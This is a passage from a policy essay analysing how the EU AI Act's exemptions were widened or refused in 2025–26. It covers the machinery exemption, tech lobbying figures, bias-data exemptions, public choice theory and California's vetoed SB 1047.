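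The bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, have their own exemptions. A provider is exempt if its system isn't intended for such images and has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. According to Soares, researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe complained that similar wording in the drafts gave little idea of what providers had to achieve. The legislators explain that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. That vague standard should become stricter as safeguards improve, whereas a fixed compute threshold loosens as developers use compute more efficiently.

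The publicity may have helped the industry elsewhere. In Caroli's account, the left of the Parliament used its bargaining power on the ban and let the right pursue the product exemption, expecting the Commission and the member states to block it. They narrowly blocked most of it.

The legislators left frontier developers' core duties on general-purpose models unchanged. They also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole supervision of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, impose fines and charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company resists certain orders. A developer that the office turns down cannot then ask a national regulator, so it has fewer chances to get a generous interpretation of the rules. But it also has only one office to persuade.

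### Who asked for what

*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals of November 2025 with papers that technology companies and their associations had sent to officials. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. The table shows some of the requests next to the law that passed.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
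|---|---|---|
| Take all regulated products out of the Act's direct rules | Manufacturers, Parliament, later the German chancellor | Machinery only |
| Delay the high-risk rules until a year after standards appear | The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope; Meta wanted to pause the whole Act | Delayed by 12 or 16 months, to fixed dates |
| End registration of systems that firms judge low-risk | The trade associations DOT Europe and DigitalEurope | Refused, but with a shorter form |
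| Let firms use sensitive personal data to find bias in any AI system | Google and ITI, another trade association | Granted, where strictly necessary and with safeguards |

The last request concerned an exemption from data protection law rather than from the AI Act's own duties. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity and health, but the 2024 Act let makers of high-risk systems use it, within limits, to correct bias. Now makers and users of other AI systems and models may do so too. This is the clearest case of large AI developers asking for a wider exemption and getting one. Yet Caroli reports that legislators across the board accepted the argument that racial bias is hard to find without data on race. Civil society groups opposed the change because it allows more collection of sensitive data.

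Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl treat the resemblance between the requests and the proposals as evidence of influence. It is some evidence, but Carpenter would not accept a match alone as proof of capture, and the Commission had its own reasons for the delay. Digital firms also lost on registration even though the Commission supported them, probably because two other institutions had to consent.

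Figures on who meets the Commission reveal little about the AI Act in particular. Soares, crediting the two campaign groups, reports that 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations (NGOs). These numbers match an analysis by the news service Table.Media, which covered meetings held by Commissioners' staff on all subjects. According to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026), 40 percent of the meetings in that analysis were with individual companies and 29 percent with trade associations. The NGOs' 16 percent was down from 22 percent during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president.

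A later count by Corporate Europe Observatory looks even more lopsided. It found that 84 percent of meetings with 13 Commissioners in 2025 were with business, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). For Valdis Dombrovskis, who leads the simplification programme, it found 182 out of 184. Table.Media reports 84 percent for his staff, presumably because it counted different meetings. Both counts suggest that business has far better access, but business also has more organisations wanting to meet, and a meeting need not change a law.

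In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament, often with AI regulation on the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The Commission also holds workshops called Reality Checks, mainly for people from companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that one consultation had 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. The campaigners say that organisers at one workshop asked for votes on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has since asked how the Commission keeps business from dominating these sessions.

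Such workshops probably influence which duties officials see as a problem. They don't explain the machinery exemption, since the Commission opposed it at first. A head of government put the decisive pressure on other governments, and neither count of Commission meetings includes that.

### Which account predicts machinery?

Lobbying spending alone does not explain who won these contests. Technology companies spend more on lobbying the EU than any other sector, €73 million according to Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026), compared with €66.7 million for banking and €52 million for energy. They won the data exemption and a delay that applied to every maker of high-risk systems, but they lost on registration, and their core duties as model developers did not change.

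Public choice theory can explain this if politicians count votes as well as money. A machinery maker employs people in its factory towns, and a German chancellor can lose office if those workers are unhappy. The largest frontier developers are American and employ comparatively few Europeans, so European politicians have less to gain by helping them. Ordinary voters are also unlikely to notice a law moving from one list in an annex to another, unlike a rule on sexual deepfakes.

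The theory has more trouble explaining why the other eleven sectors failed to win exemptions. Makers of medical devices and connected products had much the same argument as machinery makers, and a majority in Parliament behind them. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding about American lobbying fits these cases better, because defenders of existing law only had to refuse changes. An explanation based on learning may also help, since machinery may really have had the worst overlap between rules. But the European Parliament and Council refer only to "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and do not show how it differs from the other sectors.

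Lawmakers did require such a comparison for the other eleven product laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which high-risk duties it will limit for products whose own laws already give equal or better protection. The limits may not reduce the AI Act's overall protection, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months. Machinery got its exemption without waiting for this comparison, which suggests a political bargain, though sensible lawmakers might also settle the easiest case first.

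The Commission's decisions will test the theory better than the machinery case does, because the rival predictions can be stated in advance. If officials are correcting duplication, relief should go to the sectors where the laws overlap most, whether or not they are well connected. If organised interests decide, then of two sectors with the same overlap, the one backed by a powerful government should get more relief. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep lobbying, since they can cite machinery as a precedent and now need the Commission's agreement instead of a new law.

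Ideology is harder to rule out as a cause. The AI changes belong to the seventh package of laws in a wider simplification drive (European Parliament, 2026). The European Parliament's *A Digital Omnibus* describes the digital part of that drive as an agenda for competitiveness, and The Good Lobby describes a general move away from the previous Commission's green programme. When many rules loosen at once under a new political majority, a change of ideas is a plausible cause. NGOs' falling access could equally be a cause or a result of that change. In June, Parliament approved the final AI text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban*, so support extended well beyond the industry's closest allies.

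### American exemptions written before passage

US states have legislated more on AI than Congress has. The exemption in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, widened during drafting with the addition of the $100 million cost condition. To be covered, a model had to meet both that condition and the compute threshold, so adding the condition could only increase the number of exempt models.

The condition would also have loosened as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that cost $150 million would cost less than $100 million about fourteen months later, and a developer could repeat it without being covered by the bill. Because of the veto, nobody used the exemption. The fixed-cost account also predicts relief for small developers, and the bill offers little evidence either way.

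The proposed federal override of state AI laws would free every developer from the state duties it displaced, so it would work more like a repeal than a wider exemption. Firms that expect to get this override have less reason to ask each state for exemptions.

### What two years can show

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure before then what share of risky AI falls outside them. Legislators have widened some exemptions on paper and refused to widen others, but the number of systems affected is unknown.

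The European record also covers only one round of bargaining. Early signs can mislead, as they did with methyl bromide, so a first change in either direction is weak evidence about where the AI Act's exemptions will end up.
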